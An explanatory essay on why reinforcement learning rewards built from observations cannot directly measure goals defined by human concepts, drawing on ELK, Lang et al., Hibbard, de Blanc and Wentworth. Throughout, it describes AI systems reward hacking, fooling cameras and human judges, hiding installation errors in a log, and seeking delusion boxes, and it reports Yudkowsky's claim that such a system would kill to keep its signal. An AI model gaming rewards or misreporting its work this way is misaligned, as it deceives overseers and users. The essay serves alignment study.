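# Goals defined by human concepts, and why reinforcement learning cannot reward them directly

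## What does it mean for a goal to exist only in a person's ontology?

A computer program can determine the result of a chess game by applying the rules to the final position, but no program can check in the same way whether a diamond is still in a vault. It can read a camera, a scale and a lock, but if a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake of the same weight, all three readings stay the same. Keeping the diamond in the vault is still an ordinary goal, and much of what people want from AI systems is more like that than like winning at chess.

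The difference matters because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning a system acts and receives a number, the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the system so that it becomes more likely to act in ways that earn a high reward, and the cycle repeats many times over. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, is a clean case. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random play, with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. At the end of each game that the program played against itself, the rules turned the final position into an outcome z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then changed the parameters θ of a neural network so as to make this quantity small:

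$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here v is the network's forecast of the outcome, **p** holds its probabilities for the next move, and **π** holds the probabilities produced by a search through possible continuations. The last term keeps the parameters from growing large. The result of the game is z, which the rules of chess determine completely. After four hours of training, the program outplayed Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version played a hundred games against it without losing.

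Most tasks have no equivalent of AlphaZero's z. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe that games have a score or a clear winner, while answering emails, writing software and running a business have neither. They note that the objective of such a task is available only through the intentions of the person who wants it done. They propose training a reward model, a second network that learns from people's feedback to predict how they would judge a piece of behaviour, and using its predictions as the reward. A verifiable reward comes instead from a mechanical test, which a program can run on the available data to determine, without anyone's judgement, whether the system met the goal. AlphaZero's z is a verifiable reward, and so is the result of comparing a model's answer with the known answer to a sum.

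### Ontologies, latent variables and proxies

An ontology here is the set of objects, properties and relations that a person or an AI system uses to describe the world. A person's ontology contains diamonds, thieves, chairs and friends. A camera records only brightness values on a grid, so an observer has to infer a diamond from them. A latent variable is a quantity that a model of the world infers but never observes directly. In his essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, such as rocks, trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all on the photons that reach the eye. He adds that people care about the true state of these things, not their own estimate of it. For example, someone who wants other people to be happy does not get what he wants if they only look happy to him.

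Whether such a goal has been met is an objective fact, even though the categories that define it come from a person. Somebody may sort the possible locations of a diamond into "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Other categories are possible, but once these are chosen, the diamond's actual location determines which one applies, whatever anyone believes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes facts of this sort as "objective properties of the outside world".

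Some categories refer to nothing real. Wentworth imagines a person who values the happiness of ghosts, and asks what an AI system should do for that person if there are no ghosts. He concludes that because values are defined inside a person's model of the world, it is a "type error" to speak of them as actually satisfied. His own remarks about trees soften this conclusion considerably. An alien with a radically different picture of the world could still recognise the repeating pattern that people call a tree, because learning about one tree helps to predict others. Diamonds are surely more like trees than ghosts in this respect.

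A developer who wants to keep the diamond safe still needs a number to train on. *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis, 2024) criticises the field's traditional view that every goal can be expressed as maximising future reward. Even if that view is true, it shows only that a suitable reward function exists, not that anyone can write it down or compute it from the available data. In practice, the developer picks a proxy, a measurable quantity that training rewards in place of the goal.

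*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates proxies with an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, it can earn reward by closing its eyes. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, because more cleaning normally uses more bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the proxy without achieving the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls such a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match what the designer actually prefers.

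### From a passing test to good philosophy

How much a proxy leaves out depends on the goal. If the goal is only for a unit test to pass, the measurement and the goal are the same, because a unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The proxy leaves something out only if the developer has a wider goal. For example, if she wants a function that sorts any list but tests it on four lists, a function with those four answers written into it would pass. Even a complete test has to run on a physical machine, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes this point about board games, where a sensor or a set of transistors has to compute the score. Chess avoids this problem only as long as the player's actions are confined to the board.

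To check whether "the diamond is in the room", a program could measure the camera image, the weight on the pedestal, the way the stone bends light and the times at which each door opened. Every added measurement rules out some ways of losing the diamond. But none of them measures what caused the readings, which could be the diamond or something a thief arranged to produce the same readings. A person who can't follow how the robbery worked can still understand that the diamond is gone.

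"This is the same chair as a minute ago" looks just as simple. A tracking program can follow the chair through a video and confirm that its shape, colour and position match from frame to frame. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI system that describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, so it may have no single lasting object that corresponds to the chair. They think it should still answer "yes", because the person's model uses the sameness of the chair to explain why it looks practically identical at 7:05 and 7:06. If someone swaps the chair for a carefully chosen look-alike at 7:05, the frames match just as well, but it is wrong to answer that nothing has happened to the chair.

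They then imagine someone replacing the chair one tiny piece at a time within the same minute. People can argue about whether the result is the same chair, as they have argued for centuries about the ship of Theseus, but "nothing has happened to it" is still false. Whether it is the "same" chair therefore depends both on a fact about causes, which the video may not show, and on a convention about what counts as one chair, which more video would not supply.

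Many measurements bear on whether "the patient is well", including her temperature, blood pressure, blood counts, score on a questionnaire, and whether she returned to hospital within a month. They miss the tumour that nobody has scanned for and the pain that she does not mention. Wentworth uses the example of a smiling face that is really a rictus grin to show that values depend on what goes on inside things that look alike from outside. Even a perfect scan of her body would not settle whether she is well, because the answer depends partly on what she needs to be able to do. A drug that ends the pain but causes drowsiness may make one patient well, but not another who has to drive for a living.

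"This is good philosophy" is an extreme case. A program can count citations and compare an essay with published ones. If someone rewrites the argument in a formal language, a program can also check that the conclusion follows from the premises. But it has no procedure for checking whether the premises deserve belief, whether the question was worth asking, or whether a distinction clarifies anything. Competent philosophers disagree about these things even when they have read the same pages and none of them lacks relevant information. A panel's average rating is measurable, but it measures the panel's opinions rather than the quality of the philosophy.

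Neighbouring fields have had trouble with easier versions of this problem. Leike and colleagues list BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, among the poor proxies that produce degenerate solutions when a system optimises them directly. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, systems trained to produce novel scientific findings might earn the most reward by falsifying data or by p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting one that happens to look significant.

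### Three reasons why a test may be missing

These examples lack a mechanical test for different reasons, and it pays to keep the reasons apart because different remedies suit them.

Sometimes a goal depends on a fact that the sensors miss, such as whether a diamond has been stolen or a patient has a tumour, but everyone would agree on what the fact means once they knew it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists such cases as "partially observed goals", where a system can confirm the state of the outside world only through imperfect perception. Better instruments help up to a point, and so does a witness.

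A goal may depend on a concept that has no definition in terms of sensor data or physics. Nobody can write down a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a chair, and a program with a complete map of every particle in a room could not find the chair without such a rule. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about strawberries. If an AI system built one from scratch, it could be unclear whether the result was a strawberry. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats this as a separate source of problems, called "abstract rewards". It says that neural networks may have to learn such concepts, and that some inputs can make a network misapply them.

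Leike and colleagues are more hopeful about learning. They note that nobody has a formula for the visible difference between cats and dogs either, yet networks learn it from enough labelled pictures. They see no reason why networks could not also learn the concepts behind a user's intentions, though they state this as an assumption. The example shows that a system can learn a concept without a definition, but it works because the people who label the pictures can see the animal. Learning from labels therefore helps more when a definition is missing than when the facts are hidden from the labellers. If half of the dogs had been expertly disguised as cats, people could not have labelled the pictures correctly, and someone who has to label videos of a vault is in roughly this position.

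The standard may also be a matter of judgement. Two readers of a philosophy paper can have all the evidence and agree on what every word means, yet still disagree about whether the paper is any good. Philosophers dispute whether any fact would settle such a disagreement. Either way, a program that rewards good philosophy has to take its standard from someone's judgement, or from a written substitute such as a list of criteria.

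Many goals have more than one of these problems. The patient's case has all three, and even the diamond case has an unclear boundary. Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake with one who replaces its atoms with new carbon atoms, one at a time, over many years. The quick swap is a central example of an undetectable robbery. They call the slow replacement non-central, and it is hard to say when, if ever, the owner has lost her diamond.

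"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" was published in December 2021 by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment; Cotra worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. In its announcement, ARC described the core difficulty as learning a mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. Earlier writers on that problem often focused on edge cases and on actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. Christiano and colleagues deliberately set borderline cases aside and concentrate on plain facts that are hidden. They call this the narrow version of the problem, and it covers only questions that a person already understands, in situations where anyone who knew what had happened would agree on the answer.

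"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" restricts the problem to straightforward questions mostly for practical reasons. Every training method it examines could fail on a question as simple as whether the diamond is in the room, so finding a flaw did not require arguing about whether a diamond is still the same one after its atoms are slowly replaced. The question "How good are the consequences of action A?" is also well outside this narrow version. A solution would tell the vault's owner whether she still has her diamond, but it would not by itself supply a reward for good philosophy.

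## Why can a reward signal not measure such a goal directly?

A program can compute a reward only from the data it has, such as camera frames, scale readings or a judge's button presses. Let the observation o be all the data from one run of an AI system, and let the state s be everything that happens in the world during that run. The reward is a function of the observation, R(o), while the goal is a function of the state, G(s). For the diamond, G(s) is 1 if the stone is still in the vault when the run ends and 0 otherwise.

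A plan π leads to each possible state with some probability P_π(s), and each state produces observations with probabilities P(o | s) that depend on the sensors. The plan's expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \sum_o P_\pi(o)\,R(o), \qquad P_\pi(o) = \sum_s P(o \mid s)\,P_\pi(s)$$

The state of the world affects this sum only through P_π(o), the probability of each observation. If two plans give every observation the same probability, they earn the same expected reward, even if one always keeps the diamond and the other always loses it. This holds for every function R, so neither a cleverer reward formula nor more training helps. Plans that give observations nearly the same probabilities also earn nearly the same expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of every set of observations differs by at most one percentage point between two plans, the plans'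 expected rewards differ by at most 0.01.

### Guarding the diamond or photographing it

In a made-up example, the system can follow one of two plans. Under plan A, it guards the vault. The diamond stays with probability 0.90, and the camera shows a diamond in exactly those runs. Under plan B, the system props a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leaves the vault unguarded. The camera then shows a diamond with probability 0.99, but the real one stays with probability only 0.10. If the reward is 1 when the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise, plan A gets an average reward of 0.90 and plan B gets 0.99. Training that maximises expected reward therefore favours plan B, which raises the average reward by 0.09 but lowers the probability that the owner keeps the diamond by 0.80.

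A different reward would not help the owner if the camera reports only "diamond" or "no diamond", because no reward based on those two readings ranks the honest guard first. Any such reward is a fixed amount plus a bonus or a penalty for "diamond". With a bonus, B scores higher than A, and with a penalty, the best plan is to carry the diamond out in full view of the camera.

She would not find the problem in past data either. If the system has only ever guarded the vault, the camera has been right in every run, so she has no examples in which something blocks its view.

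Suppose she adds a second camera at the side of the vault, where the picture looks flat in about one run in five, and gives the reward only if both cameras show a diamond. Plan B's score drops to 0.80, below plan A's. Plan A keeps the highest score until the system's search finds something like plan C, which puts a glass copy on the pedestal.

| Plan | Diamond stays | Reward with one camera | Reward with two cameras |
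|---|---|---|---|
| A: guard the vault | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: picture in front of the camera | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| C: glass copy on the pedestal | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

How soon that happens depends on how many plans the system tries. If one plan in ten thousand deceives both cameras, a search that tries a hundred plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, and a search that tries a hundred thousand is almost certain to. The second camera therefore helps mainly when the system tries few plans. In a research agenda for aligning advanced machine learning systems, Taylor and colleagues (2016) expect that building ever more elaborate sensors will scale badly to highly capable systems.

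### Where the argument does not apply

Observations sometimes determine whether the goal was met. If the observation depends only on the state, a reward can match the goal if and only if G has the same value in states that look alike. Chess meets this condition, but the diamond example does not, because G differs between a vault with the diamond and one with a copy that looks the same.

The reward can be set to correct for random sensor error on average. For example, if a grainy camera reports a diamond in 90 per cent of runs with a diamond and 20 per cent of runs without one, a reward of about 1.14 for "diamond" and −0.29 for "no diamond" averages 1 when the diamond is there and 0 when it is not. But this correction works only if the error rates stay the same whatever the system does, and plan B raises the rate of false "diamond" reports from 20 per cent to 99.

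A later check can also separate the plans, because o then includes what the check finds. Suppose the owner opens the vault by hand in a randomly chosen fraction p of runs and bases the reward in those runs on what she finds. Plan A still earns 0.90, while Plan B earns 0.99(1 − p) + 0.10p. Guarding is therefore the better plan once p exceeds about 0.10, even without a fine for fraud. But the inspection has to expose the trick, the system must not be able to tell which runs she will inspect, and the result has to arrive while training can still use it. These conditions are much easier to meet for a vault than for medical advice whose effects take thirty years to appear.

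The argument also doesn't imply that a trained system will tamper with its camera. The argument compares plans by the reward they would earn, but a reinforcement learning system is rewarded only for what it actually does. If it never puts a picture in front of the camera during training, it never receives the 0.99. Cheating may also be more work than doing the job. Taylor and colleagues concede this about their example of a system that is asked for a sandwich and builds a virtual reality to fool its sensors. They think such cheating becomes more likely when the task is very difficult.

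### A judge instead of a camera

If we replace the camera with a person who watches the video, her rating is still a function of what she sees, even though she knows what a diamond is and can suspect a trick. Suppose she rates each run by how likely she thinks it is that the diamond is still there, and before watching she gives plan A a 95 per cent chance and plan B a 5 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, her confidence is about 0.95 if the video shows a diamond and almost zero if it doesn't. On average she rates plan A at 0.86 and plan B at 0.94.

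If she is more suspicious, both ratings fall, but B's is still higher. If she thinks the two plans equally likely, A averages about 0.48 and B about 0.52. She isn't making a mistake in either case, because seeing a diamond is evidence of a diamond, and plan B produces more of that evidence. Her ratings would be right only if she knew which plan the system was following, in which case she would have little need for the video.

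Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove general results about this situation. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. In their model the AI system sees the full state, while the person sees only an observation o and forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened. She prefers o to another observation o′ with probability

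$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')]\big), \qquad (BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here (BG)(o) is the value she expects after seeing o, β measures how consistently she picks the option that seems better to her, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this neatly. They consider the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

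If the person sees the whole state, enough comparisons determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which plan is best. If she sees only part of it, and each state s always produces the same observation O(s), standard RLHF instead learns G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s)). This is the value the run appears to have, so training maximises how good the behaviour looks to her.

Lang and colleagues classify what can go wrong. A run's overestimation error is how much better it looks than it is, and its underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is. "Deceptive inflation" means that a system has both a higher apparent value and a higher average overestimation error than some reference system. "Overjustification" means that it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but achieves less real value. For example, a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting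 last week's work keeps her supervisor well informed but has no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem compares a system that is best by apparent value, but not by real value, with one that is best by real value, but not by apparent value. It shows that the first system must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Average apparent value minus average real value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The first system has more apparent value and less real value than the second, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification) or both. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the judge's beliefs, and the theorem does not assume that the system intends to deceive.

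One example is a software assistant that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software toolkit. The person sees only a log. The assistant can run the second installation normally, skip it, or run it with a command that hides error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the person has to guess whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. If she underestimates the chance of a hidden failure, training favours hiding errors. In a second example, a successful installation of the package NumPy leaves no trace in the log by default. If the person is too quick to assume that the assistant skipped it, training favours a long, detailed log that she would rather not read. In simulations with an artificial judge, the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and in all but four cases in the NumPy example. Both examples are deliberately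 simple, so they show the mechanism without any other cause. Later experiments with human raters have looked for the same effect in language models.

### When a known belief reveals what the judge wants

The learning method is partly at fault because it treats the judge's ratings as if she had seen everything. A better method might model what she believed and use that to infer her values from her ratings. Lang and colleagues ask how much this could reveal about her values, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of her beliefs.

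The diamond example shows how two different sets of values can fit the same ratings. Suppose that when the judge sees a diamond in the video, she thinks it is real with probability 0.95 and a picture with probability 0.05, and that she gives a visibly empty vault a value of 0. If a real diamond is worth r to her and a picture is worth f, her ratings reveal only 0.95r + 0.05f. Suppose this equals 0.95. The true values r = 1 and f = 0 fit, but so do r = 0 and f = 19. A system that learned the second pair would put up pictures of diamonds, and further comparisons of the same kind would not correct it.

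If she also sees a blurred side view that leaves her undecided, with a probability of 0.5 on each possibility, and she values it at 0.5, we get a second equation, 0.5r + 0.5f = 0.5. Only r = 1 and f = 0 satisfy both equations. She never knows for certain whether she is looking at a real diamond, but we can still work out what she wants from her ratings, because her probabilities differ between the views.

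Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the feedback determines G up to a constant and a function from a set they call the ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ. The kernel, ker B, contains every function whose expected value is zero under the judge's belief after each possible observation, so adding one to G changes none of her choices. The image, im Γ, contains the functions obtained by summing a reward for each moment of a run. If the two sets share only the zero function, the judge's choices determine what she values up to a constant.

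The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example but remains in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, and the judge's choices reveal only an average of the two values. Lang and colleagues tested a learner that accounts for the judge's beliefs on four versions of these examples. It found the best behaviour in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain there. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

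Nobody could write down a person's probabilities over every possible history of a complicated world, and people surely don't carry such probabilities in their heads. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features, the higher-level properties a person cares about. Each run s has a list λ(s) of how strongly each feature is present, and the person has a list ε(o) of how strongly she believes each to be present after seeing o. Her values are weights w, one for each feature. The true value of a run is the weighted sum ⟨λ(s), w⟩, and her rating is ⟨ε(o), w⟩.

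According to Lang and Forré, the ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible run can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists that the person believes in. Loosely, her beliefs about the examples she has seen must vary in all the ways real runs can vary, but they need not be correct. In one of their examples, a person rates blocks of code that may have a security flaw or a syntax error, and may be simple or valid. One block has a security flaw that she misses. If no other block makes her suspect a flaw, her ratings contain no information about how she feels about flaws, and a function that rewards flaws fits her ratings as well as the true one. Once she also sees a block whose flaw she notices, the ambiguity disappears, although she still misjudges the first block.

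This result is encouraging, but it assumes that someone already knows the features, which of them each run really has, and what the person believes about each example. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" would always fit, but using it would require knowing in advance how good every run is. They relax the assumption by showing that a richer set of features can replace the person's own, as long as it can represent the same values and ratings and itself leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking such features from large pretrained models, but don't test this.

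Both analyses also leave out part of the owner's problem, because they address only what the person values and let the learner use the true state when it applies those values. A program that had only the video could have the correct values for the owner, 1 for a real diamond and 0 for a picture, and still be unable to determine which of them was in front of the camera.

### Rewarding the world instead of the observation

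Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a broader claim in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. He says nobody knows how to use rewards, loss functions (the error scores that training reduces) and sensory inputs to make a system's goals point to "latent events and objects and properties in the environment". He argues that existing methods work at best for relatively shallow functions of sense data and reward, and that a sufficiently powerful system optimising any of these would kill people to keep control of the signal. He allows that a system's goal might come to refer to something in the environment by accident, as human goals partly did.

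Yudkowsky's supporting point about webcams is the observation argument, and it is sound. Any webcam image is compatible with some situation that is dangerous to people, and this is a fact about the environment that no learning algorithm can change. His claim about goals goes further than this fact supports. A system trained only on runs in which it guarded the vault might have acquired the goal of keeping the diamond or the goal of keeping the image, and either would have earned the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't determine which goal the system acquires, but it doesn't follow that the system acquires the goal of keeping the image. Some researchers also reply that reward shapes a system without being its goal. Yudkowsky's "no known way" is best read as a claim that developers lack a reliable method, which is a serious complaint but weaker than a proof of impossibility.

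Taylor and colleagues call this research problem "generalizable environmental goals". They want a system to learn the goal of putting a sandwich in a room from evidence such as a camera image, a reading on a scale and a button that a person presses when she sees food. That evidence is also consistent with the goal of fooling the camera, the scale and the person. They would like a training method under which, if the system found a plan to fool every sensor at once, it would still give that plan a low score.

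In one proposed method, the system first learns a model of the world. A person then puts a real sandwich in the room, and the system records the state its model infers. It scores any other state by how close it is to the recorded one, on a short list of features chosen because they predict future observations well. A printed photograph of a sandwich looks right at first, but moving the camera would reveal the paper, so the photograph should score as far from the real sandwich. The method fails against a "delusion box", a device proposed by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that replaces everything a system observes with inputs the system chooses. If the box produces the right image for every possible camera movement, no future observation through it can distinguish it from a sandwich, so a later check helps only if it bypasses the box.

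Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement learning agent would choose to use such a box. The agent gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step with the box, but averages only r < 1 without it. If the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, trying to use it is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). For r = 0.9, trying to use the box is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.91, and the agent can raise p that far by exploring the world.

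Bill Hibbard proposed a way out. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent infer a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations, and then compute the utility of that history from what the model implies about hidden states z:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

The history includes the agent's own actions. In the vault, an agent that has just put a picture in front of the camera can therefore infer from its model that the image is no longer evidence of a diamond, so it gains nothing from the picture.

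Hibbard illustrates this with a small world of three on-off variables. The agent can observe two of them and earns utility for matching its action to the third. It also has a switch that overwrites its observations. Hibbard proves that once the agent has learned the right model, it won't use the switch. Its expected utility is the probability that it guesses the hidden variable correctly. Because the world departs from its usual pattern 1 per cent of the time, an agent that overwrites its observations guesses worse. In a fully predictable world, the agent would have no reason to keep observing once it had learned the model. Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he keeps the proposal and stresses that the utility must depend on the entire history, because the model does.

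The proposal removes a motive for self-deception, but the agent can still be wrong. If a thief leaves a perfect copy and nothing in the agent's history reveals the swap, the agent will go on counting the diamond as safe. The designer must also write a utility function over parts of a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and having the agent find the part of its learned model that fits. In the small world, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. He assumes that a matching procedure exists for harder cases but does not describe one.

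Labelled examples may not be enough to specify such a goal, as Abram Demski explains in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Suppose people label situations in which someone is or isn't building a bridge, and the system learns which states of its model go with which label. The rule "a bridge is being built" fits the labels. The rule "this is one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building" fits at least as well, because it also reproduces the labellers' mistakes. More negative examples can't rule out this second rule, since it agrees with every new label by definition. Which rule the system would learn depends on which is simpler for that system, and the labels don't determine this. Demski considers asking people about imaginary worlds that contain no labellers, where the two rules disagree, but the system would then have to describe the states of its model in terms that people understand.

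Hibbard gives "John Smith is healthy" as an example of a realistic goal. To pursue it, the agent needs a model in which something corresponds to John Smith and something else to his health. Hibbard says that if nothing in the model fits the specification, the agent either fails or keeps exploring to look for something that does.

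## What becomes of the goal if the AI divides the world up differently?

Hibbard's problem of matching a goal to a learned model also arises for goals defined much more sharply than "John Smith is healthy". In *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the wiki Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible given almost unlimited computing power. He picked diamond because it seems to have an exact physical definition. He counts any nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom, however many neutrons it has, and adds up the time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The remaining problem is to find diamonds in the agent's model.

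### Diamonds in a world without basic atoms

The programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, in which case they don't fully know what carbon is. Even if they know the physics perfectly, they may have no idea how the agent's model represents it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates the difficulty with an example in which the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent that considers only universes made of such atoms. In its model, every atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms.

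The agent later sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, which simple atoms can't explain, but all its hypotheses describe worlds made of simple atoms. The simplest one left is that an enormous computer, built of simple atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. The counting program still runs on this hypothesis, but it counts the atoms in the imaginary world around the computer. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in that world, and real diamonds, made of protons, neutrons and electrons, would be worth nothing to it.

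A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms had been atoms with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it. Even sensible rebinding requires choices. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a theory without neutrons doesn't settle whether it counts. Yudkowsky chose to include it in his definition. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since someone could know every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees.

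This problem would probably appear before the AI discovered any new physics. A realistic system would describe an aeroplane by its wings when working on aerodynamics and by its atoms when working on chemistry. According to Arbital, such a system would likely find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of. A rule that reads the old representation would then break, even though the system's understanding of physics had not changed.

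A critic in the comments under the article calls the problem an artefact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which the critic considers a dead end anyway. If a system learned from experience what "programmer" refers to, the same learning could find the programmers again after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, and Alex Turner has since proposed training a system to value diamonds without one. But the critic's approach replaces the definition with a learned correspondence, and someone still has to explain what would make that correspondence the right one.

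### Translating a utility function

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose utility function is defined on the states of an old model, O₀, but which now believes that a new model, O₁, describes its surroundings better. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the old goal may have no meaning in the new model.

Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A further matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The actions and the sensor readings are the same in both models, and only the hidden states differ. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each new state s into probabilities over the old states r. The agent can then compute the utility of a new state as an average of old utilities:

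$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \varphi(r \mid s)\,U_0(r)$$

To choose φ he borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, which means that each model can stand in for the other. Start with a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, take an action there, and translate the result back with a second map ψ. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings. De Blanc measures each discrepancy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best pair of maps minimises the total:

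$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

(His printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. His description in words gives the version above.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the table below shows how the best result matched the cells. The last column adds a different goal, under which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

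| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step to the right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect, but the middle cell doesn't translate exactly. If the agent steps right from there, it moves to cell 4. Predicting the same step through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 for cell 5 and 0.14 for cell 3. Some discrepancy always remains because a corridor of four cells can't reproduce the number of steps in a corridor of five.

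De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models. His search also got stuck in several local optima, even in the corridor. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or an agent that gets new sensors.

The method has a different weakness in the vault example. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. Suppose both models have a state with a real diamond, a state with a perfect fake and a state with an empty pedestal. The diamond and the fake look the same on camera, and the only available action is to wait. A map that swaps the diamond and the fake then has a total discrepancy of zero, as does the correct map. If the search returns the swapped map, the agent will value the fake. The tie disappears if the models include a theft that replaces a real diamond with a fake and never the reverse,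 because under the swapped map thefts would replace fakes with diamonds. So the method can distinguish states that look the same, as long as they behave differently somewhere in the model.

The total also doesn't reflect which distinctions matter to the goal. In a model with millions of states, a map could fit very well overall and still blur the one distinction the owner cares about, much as it blurs the middle cell. And because every new state has to be matched to something in the old model, the search returns a map even if the old concept referred to nothing. If an agent valued the happiness of ghosts, the search would find some states to treat as happy ghosts.

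### When the old model is in someone's head

De Blanc's programmers wrote the old model and can inspect it, but nobody can inspect a person's model of the world in the same way. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* asks which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here.

Let Λ_H be the latent variables in the person's model M_H, and let u(Λ_H) be how much she values them. An AI system could choose the action a with the highest value of

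$$\mathbb{E}[u(\Lambda_H) \mid a, M_H]$$

This expression is well defined, but it uses her predictions, mistakes included. Wentworth points out that some actions may not even fit into her model, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. The system would do better to predict with its own model M_A and its own variables Λ_A, but then it needs a function f that computes her variables from its own:

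$$\mathbb{E}[u(f(\Lambda_A)) \mid a, M_A]$$

Here f serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ. Without f, the system must plan either with a worse model or without the person's values.

Asking her for more judgements doesn't necessarily supply f. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and has him rank them. In some of these worlds there is a genocide in a country that rarely appears in the pictures. He ranks these worlds low only when he notices mass graves, usually in a picture of a news report, and the system infers that he wants mass killings kept out of the news. This is the problem of hidden facts again. But as Wentworth notes, we can call that inference wrong only if "genocide" already refers to something beyond the man's own estimate. So f has to capture that reference.

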